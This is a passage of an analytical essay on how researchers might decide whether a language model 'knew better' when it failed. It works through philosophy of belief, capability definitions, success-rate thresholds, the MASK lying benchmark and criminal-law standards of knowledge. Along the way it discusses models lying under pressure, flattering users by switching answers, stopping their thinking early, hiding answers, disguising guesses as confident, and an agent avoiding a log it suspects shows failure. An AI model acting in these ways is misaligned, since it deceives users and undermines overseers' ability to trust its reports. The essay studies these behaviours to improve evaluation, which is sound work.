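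Fierro and colleagues tested some of the definitions on a small Llama model, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the statement, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. So it failed the true-belief definition. It passed the justified version because it could explain step by step which mammalian features platypuses have, and the predictive version because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is correct for nearly all mammals.

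The true-belief definition is too strict for people as well as models, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The predictive definition avoids this problem by counting only relevant consequences, but someone still has to decide which ones are relevant, and that depends on the situation. For example, being able to answer the reverse question matters in a pub quiz, but not to a tourist who only wants to find the club.

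Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition overall, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. The two groups split on plain true belief, with 49% of the philosophers disagreeing and 52% of the computer scientists agreeing. The predictive definition is probably the closest to how researchers test models, yet 60% of the philosophers rejected it. Both groups rejected the knowledge bank.

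When asked whether language models know anything now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups thought a language model could know something in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The survey was small, and its wording may have affected the results. It did not mention that the true-belief definition covers everything that follows from a belief, and it described predictive knowledge as "useful", which Fierro and colleagues suspect misled some people.

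The most popular definition of knowledge complicates the "knew better" test. If a model has to aim at the truth to know something, we need to establish one of its aims before we can say what it knows. This aim is the one that led to the belief, not the one behind a particular answer, but it is no easier to observe.

### Information that depends on the question

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a man called Jack whose neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he struggles and can't answer.

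If we say that Jack believes the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, we would expect him to answer both questions. If we say he doesn't believe it, we would expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to say what information he can access in each situation that might call for it. They call these situations *elicitation conditions* and list them in an *access table*. Here is one for model B, on the assumption that thinking helps it:

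| Elicitation condition | Relevant information that model B can access |
|---|---|
| Given the band, asked for the club | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| Given the club, asked for the band, with no time to think | None |
| Given the club, asked for the band, after listing Manchester bands and where each started | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |

Thinking has its own row because it can make old information available for a new purpose. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt". Most people know how to spell "dreamt", but it may take them a while to think of it.

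The rows of an access table can also contain probabilities. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives each condition its own set of probabilities. Model A, which answers half the questions correctly in each direction, would have 50% in both of the first two rows, while model B would have 100% in one and 0% in the other. The table can therefore represent both knowledge that comes in degrees and knowledge that is available only in some contexts.

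Elga and Rayo think it is appropriate to say that someone believes something when that person's table predicts enough of the behaviour we associate with the belief, and they doubt that any simple rule can capture how much is enough. They reject the rule that someone believes whatever appears in at least one row. That rule is close to how Calderon and colleagues define encoding, though not to how they define knowledge.

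Critics worry that an access table merely lists what someone does, because a table with enough rows could fit any behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be narrow enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to describe it systematically. "Given the second name, asked for the first" is a good row for a model like B if the same pattern appears across many facts.

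By that standard, Codex's table might also need a row for "after buggy examples". But Elga and Rayo's tables predict what someone will do only when combined with what that person wants, so we can't fill in the row without assuming something about the model's aim. Model B is an easier case because it is hard to think of any aim that naming the wrong band would serve.

Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open what causes the pattern of access. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts their approach with one that explains limited access by how a thinker processes stored information. In language models, researchers can investigate the cause directly, as in the dispute over whether a model stores "A is B" and "B is A" separately.

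### Neither believing nor not believing

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, goes further and says that some questions about what a person believes have no yes-or-no answer. On his account, believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways we associate with the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, and feel surprised to find none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone with all of them has the belief, someone with none lacks it, and many people fall in between.

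Model B would be an in-between case. It names the club when given the band, and it might also object if someone said that Oasis first played in London, or infer that the band's first gig was in Manchester. But it can't name the band that started at the Boardwalk. Schwitzgebel lets the person describing the belief judge how close a match the situation requires, so saying that Model B "knows" might be fair when someone is planning a tour of Oasis landmarks but misleading when someone is picking a quiz team. His account also includes conscious feelings such as surprise. We don't know whether language models have any, so we would have to judge them on the rest of the account.

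In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) objects that ordinary degrees of belief can explain such cases. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a teacher who always lists the low prime numbers correctly but defines them in a way that wrongly includes 1. Rowbottom thinks she has inconsistent beliefs. In other cases, a person's degree of belief may change sharply with the context, as model B's probability for the Oasis fact depends on the question.

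Elga and Rayo reply to views on which beliefs come and go depending on the question asked. Before anyone asks Jack a question, something about him must explain why he could answer one question at once and not the other. If a theory attributes this to a memory that becomes a belief only when the right question comes up, it still has to specify which questions those are, and that specification is an access table.

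Rowbottom also imagines someone who knows the ice on a pond is dangerously thin, skates warily, and keeps quiet because he would enjoy seeing someone fall through. He shows only some of the expected dispositions, yet he fully believes that the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel can accept this because his account has *excusing conditions*, under which deliberately hiding a belief doesn't count against having it.

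So we can't tell whether a language model's wrong answer is evidence that it lacks a belief until we know whether it was hiding the right answer. Schwitzgebel suggests a way to find out. When people conceal a belief, the unusual behaviour tends to disappear once they no longer have a reason to conceal it. Likewise, a model that hides an answer to avoid some consequence should start giving it when researchers remove the consequence. Model B should keep failing whatever the consequences, and succeed only when researchers change the question.

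Other philosophers think that a belief is whatever *causes* the behaviour. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) calls such theories deep and Schwitzgebel's superficial. A deep theory might give a definite answer about model B if researchers could show that the model's parameters link Oasis to the club but not the club to Oasis. "In between" would then describe only our difficulty in summarising this.

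Someone who is in between believing and not believing a claim may not be in between knowing and not knowing it. Most philosophers assume that anyone who knows something also believes it, but Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) dispute this in *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*.

### Belief above a threshold

On a simpler account, the *Lockean thesis*, believing something means giving it a probability above some threshold, such as 90%. Model A, at 50%, would have no belief about where Oasis first played. Model B would have one when asked for the club but not when asked for the band.

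The thesis leads to two well-known puzzles. In the *lottery paradox*, 100 people each buy a ticket and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so someone with a 90% threshold believes that each ticket will lose but is certain that one will win. In the *preface paradox*, a careful historian believes every statement in her new book but writes in the preface that it must contain some errors. If the book makes 20 independent claims and she is 95% sure of each, the chance that they are all true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

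The same arithmetic affects the "knew better" test, because the test often requires a model to know two things at once. Suppose a model can produce the right answer in 90% of attempts and can tell what the user wants in 90%, and that the two are independent. It then does both in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attempts. With a threshold of 85%, researchers would conclude that the model knew better if they tested the two separately, but not if they tested them together.

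Someone who accepts the Lockean thesis can reply that believing several things separately does not commit a person to believing them all together. This reply is reasonable, since the historian seems sensible. But anyone who sets a threshold for the "knew better" test must then say whether the threshold applies to each piece of knowledge or to all the pieces together. Raising the threshold to 100% would remove the puzzles, but then people and models would believe almost nothing.

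A high probability doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. In a lottery with a million tickets, you can be 99.9999% sure that yours will lose, but most people would hesitate to say before the draw that you *know* it will. Similarly, a model that has never come across some obscure band can say no when asked whether the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and it will almost always be right. Defenders of the thesis can answer that it is only about belief and that knowledge requires something more. That seems right, but it means that a high success rate can't by itself show that a model knows something.

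A low success rate can also be misleading. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a method from educational testing that treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. A test-taker with every skill that a question needs still gets it wrong at some *slip rate*, s, and one who lacks a skill sometimes gets it right at a *guess rate*, g:

- probability of a right answer with the skills = 1 − s
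- probability of a right answer without them = g

Suppose that s is 20% and that a model with no idea which band played at the Boardwalk would guess Oasis 5% of the time. Model A's four right answers out of eight would then be about 129 times as likely if it had the fact as if it lacked it. On a yes-or-no question, with a guess rate of 50%, the same score would be about six times as likely if it lacked the fact. So the same success rate can support opposite conclusions, depending on how easy the answer is to guess. *Position* warns that such methods were designed for people and need adapting for AI. For instance, the model's attempts may not be independent, and no one knows its true slip rate.

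Another option is to use two thresholds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as beyond a model's ability if the model's chance of success is close to zero, and within its ability if the chance is above a higher threshold that separates reliable success from lucky guesses. Results vary a lot on tasks in between. These thresholds give Schwitzgebel's middle category numerical bounds, but someone still has to choose them.

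### What a model could do if it tried

Under the Codex definition, a model is capable of a task if anyone can get the model to do it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin think a right answer isn't enough, because a model can produce one by coincidence. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but the answer isn't evidence that the model can add.

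One account of what models can do is based on the old idea that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. On this account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a particular prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model *tries* to do a task, in this sense, if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at that task. This doesn't require the model to have a will or any feeling of effort.

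They also propose a practical test of whether a model is trying. Its output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. A model that is trying to add should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". Researchers would discard the outputs that fail this test and judge the model's ability from the rest.

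A model that tries and fails under good conditions lacks the ability, so its failure differs from that of a model that has the ability but doesn't try. Suppose a model gives the right answer until a user suggests a wrong one, then switches to whatever the user suggests. The user's opinion is irrelevant to the question, so the model no longer counts as trying to answer it. Its output is better explained as aimed at agreeing with the user.

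But the definition of ability now includes the question of intent. Researchers can at least test Harding and Sharadin's notion of trying, so it is more useful than a general question about a model's motives. The test does not always match the definition, though. Model B fails the second condition if it names a different wrong band each time someone rewords the question, and it fails the first if it names the Beatles for every club. In both cases, the best explanation may still be that it was trying to name the band but did not know which one it was.

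The test would also imply that Llama wasn't trying to answer when it switched from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, which is just as doubtful. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test is only one way of applying the definition, and that researchers may need to look inside the model to see what it was doing.

The definition itself has an older problem. Someone might be able to dance if she tried, yet be too nervous ever to try. Philosophers call this the *Lehrer–Chisholm objection*. Harding and Sharadin's equivalent is a model that developers have trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can write hate speech.

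They suggest an amendment that requires only that some *other* action is available to the model and that trying it would usually lead to success. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This fits model B well. It may be very unlikely to name Oasis straight away but quite likely, when it has room to think, to start a list of Manchester bands that would lead it to the answer. If it would never start such a list, it lacks the ability in the amended sense. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the amendment, which comes from work on human abilities, does not escape the original objection.

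The amendment also makes ability depend on what a model is likely to do. That is a drawback for a test of misalignment, because training that makes a model less likely to do what users want could then count as removing the ability rather than changing the model's aims.

### Do a model's statements guide its behaviour?

All of this assumes that what a model knows can influence what it does. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, denies this. His main example is that a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, even obscure ones, and then make an illegal move. Broersen thinks this happens because the model learned to state the rules from texts about them, and learned to play from records of games. Its statements and moves usually agree because the people who wrote the texts and played the games knew the rules, but he thinks nothing inside the model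 makes one depend on the other.

Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would state the wrong rules, play by the right ones, and have no way of detecting the conflict. He infers that a model's stated knowledge *never* guides its behaviour, and that more training only makes the gap between the two harder to see.

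If this is correct, o3's ten admissions that its plan went against the user's intention are no evidence of what guided the plan. People's words and actions can also diverge. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but act as if they think otherwise, and he treats them as neither fully having nor fully lacking the belief. Broersen's claim is stronger, because he thinks the gap between words and actions in chatbots is permanent and complete.

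The thought experiment shows, at most, that training *could* produce a model whose statements and behaviour conflict, and Broersen did not train one. It doesn't show that the two are unconnected in every model. A person who learned chess from such books might also recite one set of rules and play by another, but we wouldn't conclude that nobody's knowledge of the rules affects their play.

There is also direct evidence that what a model writes can affect what it does next. Gekhman and colleagues put lists of related facts into prompts, and these helped more than filler did, so the content of the text made a difference. A mechanism in the model lets earlier text influence later text, but Broersen thinks it is a stretch to say that this gives the model access to what sentences mean. Even if Broersen is right, a model that writes out a rule before it moves differs from one that doesn't, because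 the written rule can affect the move.

His argument also doesn't apply neatly to the Oasis example. He says that a model's statements can't diverge from its knowledge when the behaviour in question is telling the truth, because he treats the two as the same thing. But model B gives a true answer to one question and a false answer to the other, so truth-telling can be inconsistent too.

A weaker version of Broersen's view is more plausible. A model's correct statement of a rule does not show that the rule guides its behaviour, so researchers have to test whether it does. They can use Broersen's own standard, that when knowledge guides behaviour, different knowledge would usually have led to different behaviour. For example, they could teach a chess-playing model, using only written descriptions, that knights now move three squares in a straight line. If the model then describes the new rule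 correctly but still moves its knights the old way, its stated knowledge isn't guiding its play. If its moves change too, Broersen is wrong, at least in this case.

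## How much knowing should the test require?

An experiment with new chess rules could show whether knowing a rule guides a model's moves. It wouldn't settle how reliably, or under how many prompts, the model must state the rule before we say it knew it. Researchers could set this threshold at different levels, and their choice changes whether even a wrong answer to a simple question counts as misalignment.

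### One missed question under seven rules

Imagine a model with these success rates on four questions about Oasis's first gig. All the numbers are invented.

| Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, easier wording | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Direct, harder wording | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reverse, easier wording | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Reverse, harder wording | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A user asks the reverse question in its harder wording, and the model names the wrong band. Assume that the model could tell the user wanted the right band, so that the verdict depends only on whether it knew the answer. Seven rules could decide this:

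- *Any prompt*: the model succeeds under at least one prompt, or after light further training.
- *Every prompt*: it succeeds under every reasonable prompt.
- *Average*: it succeeds on average across reasonable prompts. This rule is adapted from *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models.
- *Same conditions*: it succeeds on the exact question it missed, in the same setting.
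- *Same thinking time*: it succeeds on some clear wording of the user's question, with no more thinking than it had when it failed.
- *Internals*: someone can read the answer from its activations.
- *Used elsewhere*: it used the fact in another part of the same task.

The success rates determine the verdicts under the first five rules. For each rule, the table gives the relevant rate and the verdict at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7.

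| Rule | The model failed without thinking | The model failed with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt | 0.95: knew at both | 0.95: knew at both |
| Every prompt | 0.10: did not know at either | 0.60: knew at 0.5 only |
| Average | 0.55: knew at 0.5 only | 0.79: knew at both |
| Same conditions | 0.10: did not know at either | 0.60: knew at 0.5 only |
| Same thinking time | 0.40: did not know at either | 0.85: knew at both |

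Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 changes three of the ten verdicts. If the model failed with thinking on, it knew the answer under all five rules at 0.5, but under only three at 0.7. If it failed with thinking off, the rules give conflicting verdicts at each cut-off.

Calderon and colleagues define knowledge by the every-prompt rule. If the model had encoded the fact, they would class the fact as "recall with thinking" at a cut-off of 0.5 and as a recall failure at 0.7. The proportions in their overall results also changed with the cut-off, but at every cut-off they tried, more than 10% of the facts were ones that models knew only with thinking.

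Measurement error adds to the problem. Suppose researchers estimate the 0.60 rate from eight attempts. With a cut-off of 0.7, they would wrongly conclude that the model knew the answer about 32% of the time, and a cut-off of 0.5 is no more reliable. They would need roughly 65 attempts to reduce the error rate to 5% at either cut-off.

### Counting any success as knowledge

Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given answer, so a rule that accepted a single success would credit it with almost every ability. The any-prompt rule can exclude UNIFORM by requiring reliable success under at least one prompt.

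The any-prompt rule turns nearly every recall failure into misalignment. Calderon and colleagues broke down the facts that models did not know under the every-prompt rule by the kind of question they failed. The larger models failed only in the reverse direction for 40% to 50% of these facts, and in both directions for another 15% to 30%. They could therefore still answer in one direction for 70% to 85% of the facts. Under the any-prompt rule, the models knew all of those facts, so every missed question about them would count against their alignment.

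Allowing light training makes the rule looser still. Researchers disagree about whether to allow it, though the Codex definition does. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A model that names Oasis only after being trained on other bands would therefore have the ability under the Codex definition but not under the one in *The Master Key Hypothesis*.

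One way to make "light" more precise is to measure how much a model takes in from its training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. For *n* training examples, the measure is

excess description length = total cost of the training answers when the model first meets them − *n* × average cost of a new answer after training.

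Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, starting at 3 bits per answer and ending at 0.5. At the final rate, 100 answers would total 50 bits, and the excess is whatever a model uses beyond that. The first model stays at 3 bits for ten examples, then drops to 0.5, so its total is 75 bits and its excess is 25. The second improves steadily, averaging 1.75 bits, so its total is 175 bits and its excess is 125. Both models improved by the same amount, but the second had to absorb five times as much information, so the first is more likely to have had the ability already.

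This helps more with skills than with single facts. Picking out one band from about a thousand takes only 10 bits, so teaching a model the answer can take as few bits as eliciting it. Donoway and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the training method, and that some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format. A limit of, say, 30 bits would therefore mean different things in different experiments.

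### Excusing a model that withholds what it knows

Stricter rules avoid blaming models for poor recall, but they can excuse a model that lies. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models with 1,500 prompts that pressured them to state something false, for example in a press statement. They also asked the models about the same facts neutrally. The ten models in their main comparison, all from 2024 and early 2025, contradicted their neutral answers in 27% to 63% of cases.

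Suppose a model gives the true answer 95% of the time when asked neutrally but only 5% of the time under pressure. Under the same-conditions rule, it did not know the answer when it failed, because it rarely answers correctly under pressure. Under this rule, a model knew better only if it usually succeeds in the conditions where it failed, as the imaginary model does on the harder reverse question with thinking on. But a rare failure in those conditions looks like a random slip. The rule therefore faults models for occasional bad luck while excusing consistent lying, which is roughly the opposite of what the test is for.

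The every-prompt rule has the same fault if pressure prompts count as reasonable. Researchers can avoid this by admitting only neutral prompts, but the rule then excuses lies about any fact that a model can recall in only one direction. Suppose a model lists liver damage among a drug's side effects but can't name the drug when asked what might be damaging a patient's liver. If a manufacturer's instructions led the model to tell a patient that the drug was safe for the liver, it would not count under the rule as knowing that this was false.

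Averaging hides the difference between the two directions. Without thinking, the imaginary model scores 0.85 on direct questions and 0.25 on reverse ones, for an average of 0.55. If the test had three reverse questions for every direct one, the average would be 0.40, which falls below the 0.5 threshold and changes the verdict. The definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* also requires that the ability survive small changes in wording. A drop from 0.40 to 0.10 between two wordings of the same question probably fails that requirement, whatever the average.

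The same-thinking-time rule treats poor recall more fairly because if a model can reach an answer only by thinking, missing it with thinking off does not count against the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating any setting that never varies as part of the model, so if a company always runs a model with thinking off, the results with thinking on in effect describe a different model.

But many models decide how long to think. Calderon and colleagues note that to use thinking well, a model must recognise when its direct recall is not enough. If a model stops early to save effort, as Greenblatt suspected some models did, the lack of thinking still excuses its failure under the rule, even though the model caused that lack.

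The last two rules need evidence other than success rates. A probe might rank Oasis above other bands in the imaginary model's activations, but this could be information that the model never uses, like the ranking of "Volvo Buses" in Gemma 2.

A model's use of a fact elsewhere in the same task is better evidence that it knew the fact. Suppose the model writes a page on Manchester's music history, says there that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and then names another band in a caption under a photo of the club. Poor recall is an unlikely explanation, because the fact was already in the model's text and models can easily reverse a statement in their prompt. A test that required this kind of evidence would still count the triangle failure, in which a model worked out 24 and wrote 48, as knowing better. It also couldn't be applied to a task with only one question, and it would miss knowledge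 that a model keeps out of its text.

### Letting the purpose set the threshold

Every rule misclassifies something, so it may be a mistake to look for one that works everywhere. Barnes wanted to find out whether a model could use what it knows in a plan that outsmarts people who don't know it, and thought that something close to knowledge could be enough "for our purposes".

A low threshold makes sense for that purpose. A model carrying out a plan may be able to choose its own wording, think for longer and try again. Even a success rate of 0.10 gives it an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and it can use that success if it recognises the right answer.

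Harding and Sharadin also think the required reliability depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be enough to cause concern. But to say that someone can spot forged Ming vases, we would want to see them succeed with many, since anyone can be lucky with one.

Other purposes call for other thresholds. A company that wants to know whether its customers will get the right answer should test the model the way they will use it. An engineer who wants to fix the failure needs to know what changes the success rate, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.60 with thinking is more useful than a verdict at any threshold.

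In the worked case, the model answers the easier direct question 95% of the time, so it could easily use the fact in a plan that started from Oasis. For Barnes's purpose, it knows where the band first played. The user's question was not part of any plan, though. There is reason to be careful with a model that has information it could use against people, but having that information is not evidence that the model was aiming at something other than the right band when it missed the question. Barnes's purpose therefore justifies a low threshold when researchers assess danger, but not when they classify failures.

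People may also choose whichever purpose gives the verdict they want. A developer could judge its model under the same-conditions rule and find that it almost never knew better, while a critic could use the any-prompt rule and find that it almost always did. They could reduce this risk by stating the purpose and the threshold before the test, and by publishing the success rates. Both sides can agree on those rates even when they reach different verdicts.

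### Degrees and a third verdict

Researchers could also measure the share of failures that a change prevents, instead of asking for a yes or no. If 100 users asked the imaginary model the harder reverse question, it would miss about 90 times without thinking and about 40 times with it. Turning on thinking would therefore prevent about 50 of the 90 failures, or 56%. Researchers could then identify a cause and a remedy without deciding whether the model knew the answer. The same calculation for a lying model would give the share of its false statements that disappear when researchers remove the pressure.

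A single score may not show why a model fails. If the imaginary model names the same wrong band whenever it fails, its error incoherence, by the squared-distance version of the measure used by Hägele and colleagues, is 10% without thinking and 60% with it. The rest of the error is bias, so a model that struggles to recall a name would look almost entirely misaligned without thinking, and much less so with time to think.

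Hägele and colleagues suggest dividing bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. This would separate a badly chosen objective from other causes, but a forgotten band and a wrong goal learned in training would both fall into the first part.

Another option is to add a third verdict, "undetermined". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* leaves room for this by using two cut-offs. If these were 0.2 and 0.8, the imaginary model would count as knowing the answer at rates of 0.95 and 0.85, and as not knowing it at 0.10. The verdict would be "undetermined" at 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40. There are now two cut-offs to argue about instead of one, but a small measurement error near either matters less, because it can change "knew" to "undetermined" but not to "did not know".

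MASK already uses a verdict of this kind. Ren and colleagues asked each model the neutral question three times and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers were inconsistent or showed no knowledge, they recorded "no belief" and did not count a false statement under pressure as a lie.

This works well for the Oasis failure. Suppose researchers ask the harder reverse question neutrally three times, with thinking off. If the model's wrong answers always name the same band, it will name that band all three times in about 73% of cases. MASK would treat this as a false belief, and a model that repeated it to a user would be honest. If the model names a different band each time, it has no belief. The wrong answer doesn't count as a lie in either case.

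The method's automated verdicts agreed with human labels in only 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases. The researchers also built the intent to mislead into their scenarios rather than checking for it in each answer. Not every lie is misalignment in Christiano's sense, either. A model that knowingly writes a false press statement may be doing exactly what its operator wants.

"Undetermined" seems especially suitable for single failures. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) judges models on groups of similar items because a single failure may come from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer. Researchers could conclude from such a group that pressure makes a model lie about drug safety, while leaving open whether one particular false answer was a lie.

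Developers might put every awkward failure in the third category and leave it there. To prevent this, when they call a case undetermined, they should name the test that would settle it, such as repeating the question with thinking on or with the pressure removed. The category may shrink as models improve, since Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often.

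### What criminal law counts as knowledge

Criminal courts face a similar problem, because many offences require that the defendant knew some fact. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal laws, counts people as knowing that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. Below knowledge, it recognises lesser degrees of fault. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, describes these provisions as the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law. There are four levels:

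- *Purpose*: the person consciously aims at the conduct or its result.
- *Knowledge*: the person is aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain of the result.
- *Recklessness*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- *Negligence*: the person should have been aware of such a risk.

American states define knowledge differently, so the same state of mind can count as knowledge in one state and recklessness in another. Delaware has enacted the high-probability rule and its exception, according to Justia's *§ 255. Knowledge of high probability* (2025). Missouri adopted the Code's definition of knowledge but left that rule out. The opinion in Open Casebook explains that Missouri's wording, read literally, does not cover people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. The court therefore held that awareness of a high probability proved only recklessness,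 according to Lexplug's *State v. Nations*. A memo from the North Dakota Legislature notes that in Wisconsin, believing that the fact exists is enough for knowledge.

The high-probability rule concerns how likely a fact seems to a person at the time, not how often that person would answer a question correctly, so it does not correspond to any of the success rates in the worked case. If the imaginary model is confident that some other band started at the Boardwalk, it actually believes something else, and the exception would clear it.

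The rule fits a model's knowledge of its own errors much better. In the earlier example, a model guessed at the capital of Burkina Faso but claimed to be 90% sure. If it had access to its own probabilities, it was aware of a high probability that its answer was wrong. Under the Code, that awareness might well count as knowing that it was making a false claim, and the model was at least reckless. A model is therefore more culpable under the legal rule for disguising a guess than for failing to recall a fact.

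The Code also offers a way to combine the different things a model might know. It requires some level of fault for each material element of an offence, and where the grade of the offence depends on that level, the lowest level sets the grade. Under this approach, if a model knew the right answer but was only reckless about what the user wanted, its failure would count as reckless, and researchers would not have to multiply two success rates and compare the result with a cut-off.

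American courts have also dealt with people who avoid finding out. An excerpt on the legal site Alexi quotes *United States v. Jewell*, a 1976 federal appeals court decision, which held that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable." A coding agent that avoided opening a log because it suspected a script had failed would be in a similar position. Treating such avoidance as knowledge would close the gap in the same-thinking-time rule, which excuses a model that cuts its own thinking short. But this would again require evidence of intent, because someone would have to show that the model suspected a problem and avoided checking on purpose.

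The comparison also fails because purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what a person is aware of, and we don't know whether language models are aware of anything. Researchers could instead ask whether the knowledge was active when the model failed, but this is a different standard.

Courts also rely on what people are normally like. A jury would hardly believe a witness who said that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and then denied knowing which of several bands had started there. For a language model, the denial could be true. Negligence raises the same problem, since the Code defines it by the care that a reasonable person would take. By that standard, a model that can't reverse a simple fact would look grossly careless, even though the likely cause is the order of the words in its training data.

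A court judges a single past act that nobody can repeat, and it requires strong proof because it may punish the defendant. Researchers, by contrast, can ask a model the same question a hundred times, with and without thinking or pressure. A developer deciding whether to release a model may also reasonably prefer the risk of holding back an aligned model to the risk of releasing a misaligned one, and so hold it back on evidence too weak to convict a person.
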